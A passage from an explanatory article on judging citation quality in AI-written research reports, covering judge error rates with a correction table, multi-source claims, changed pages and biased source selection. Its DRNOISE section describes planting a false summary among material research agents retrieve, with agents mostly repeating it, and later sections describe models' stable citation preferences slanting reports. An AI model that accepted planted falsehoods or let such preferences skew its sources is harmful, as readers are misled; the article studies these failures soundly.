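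Even an accurate judgment of whether a source supports a claim may miss what makes a citation good. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) asked people to read all the retrieved passages and then rate citations from 1 to 5. For whole answers, an older automatic version of citation recall correlated at only 0.22 with these ratings. A recall score with GPT-4o as the judge reached 0.53, so the older judge explains part of the weak correlation. Their own method, which also considers the uncited passages, reached 0.67.

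The ratings also depended on the source's credibility. Xu and colleagues note that a science fiction film script can support a sentence about inertia, but a physics book would be a better source. A partly supportive source can also deserve some credit when nothing better is available.

### What a score of 75 percent can mean

A judge's errors can push a score up or down. Suppose a judge accepts a share *a* of the supported claims and wrongly accepts a share *b* of the unsupported ones. The true share of supported claims is then:

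```
true share = (reported share − b) / (a − b)
```

The table applies this to a reported score of 75 percent, close to VeriTrace's result with DeepSeek. The first row uses the agreement rates from DeepResearch Bench. The other rows use error rates from one set of search-engine answers in AttributionBench, where half the claims were supported.

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | True share behind a reported 75% |
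|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench's judge | 96% | 8% | 76% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 83% | 39% | 82% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 93% | 66% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5, trained for the task | 77% | 13% | 96% |

With DeepResearch Bench's judge, the errors almost cancel out. With the other judges, the same 75 percent could mean that about a third of the claims have support or that nearly all of them do. Current judges should be much better than GPT-4 was in 2024, but a score still needs both error rates, because a single agreement figure can't show whether the score is too high or too low.

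The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new reports, which is doubtful because difficult subjects and long pages can change them. The DeepResearch Bench rates also come from only 100 pairs. If the judge accepted 15 percent of unsupported claims instead of 8 percent, the corrected figure would fall from 76 to 74 percent.

Errors also shrink the measured differences between systems. With the GPT-4 judge that reasoned first, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 4.4 points. A judge that is more lenient towards one system's writing style could reverse the systems' order.

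### Claims that need several sources

Some claims, like the earlier one about new buses and drivers, need several sources together, and some also need a calculation. Suppose the trial report gives a bus's range as 200 kilometres in mild weather and 32 percent less at −10 °C, and the council minutes give the length of one daily route as 150 kilometres. The bus's range at −10 °C is then 136 kilometres, so the two sources together show that it can't complete the route on one charge at that temperature.

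*Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard called evidence closure for assistants that answer questions from personal records. The system divides an answer into its smallest factual claims. Each claim must cite at least one passage and must follow from the cited passages taken together.

Cheng and colleagues give the example of a family relationship that follows from a hospital registration slip, a bank transfer and a chat message, none of which proves it alone. The answer must cite all three original records, because a summary that links them is not evidence. If the records do not establish the claim, the assistant should decline to answer or ask the user. They have not built the program that would check this, and they acknowledge that any such program would make errors.

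The same standard would suit a research report if the section planner puts all the necessary sources in the bound set. A reliance test can also check each step. If someone changes the route length in the minutes from 150 to 120 kilometres, a writer that used the minutes should now say the bus can complete the route.

### Missing context and changed pages

Missing context can mislead a judge as well as a writer. If the quotation leaves out that drivers ran the cabin heating at full power, a judge that sees only the quotation will approve the claim that 32 percent is the normal loss in cold weather.

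Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that citing single sentences can omit information a reader needs to verify an answer. They propose citing short parts of sentences that together are enough to verify it. This should help readers, but a judge still needs the surrounding page to find a condition the citation leaves out.

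A page can also change after the writer cites it. If the transit agency later revises the loss to 28 percent, a reader who follows the link won't find the report's figure there, even though the citation was correct when the model wrote it. A benchmark that downloads the pages again months later would count this as the writer's error.

Cheng and colleagues propose permanent records, each with separate dates for the event it describes and for when the system received it. Corrections are added as new records, and the old ones stay in place. A research system could similarly save a dated copy of each cited page so that an auditor can check the version the writer used. It could then compare that copy with the live page and warn readers of any changes.

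### Wrong sources and slanted selection

A source can support a claim, and the writer can have relied on it, even if the source is wrong. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this by adding a false summary to the material that research agents could find. In all 100 runs, the agent retrieved both the false summary and at least one record that supported the truth, but it answered correctly only 12 times. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised this to 28. An agent that cited the false summary for its answer would pass a test of whether the source supports the claim, and probably a test of whether the agent relied on the source.

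The choice of sources can mislead readers even if every source is accurate. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) measured how readily language models cited each of 120 papers. Changing the order of the papers barely affected the pattern, with a correlation of 0.989 against a maximum of 0.993. Replacing details such as metadata lowered the correlation only to 0.938, so the preferences mostly followed the abstracts. *CITECHOICE* (2026) presents the same facts in differently structured documents to see which ones search agents cite.

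Stable preferences like these could slant many reports in the same way. In the bus report, a planner might choose manufacturers' clear, well-organised published trials and leave out a transit agency's untidy records of breakdowns. The writer could then rely on every trial and report it accurately, but still give readers too favourable a picture of the buses.
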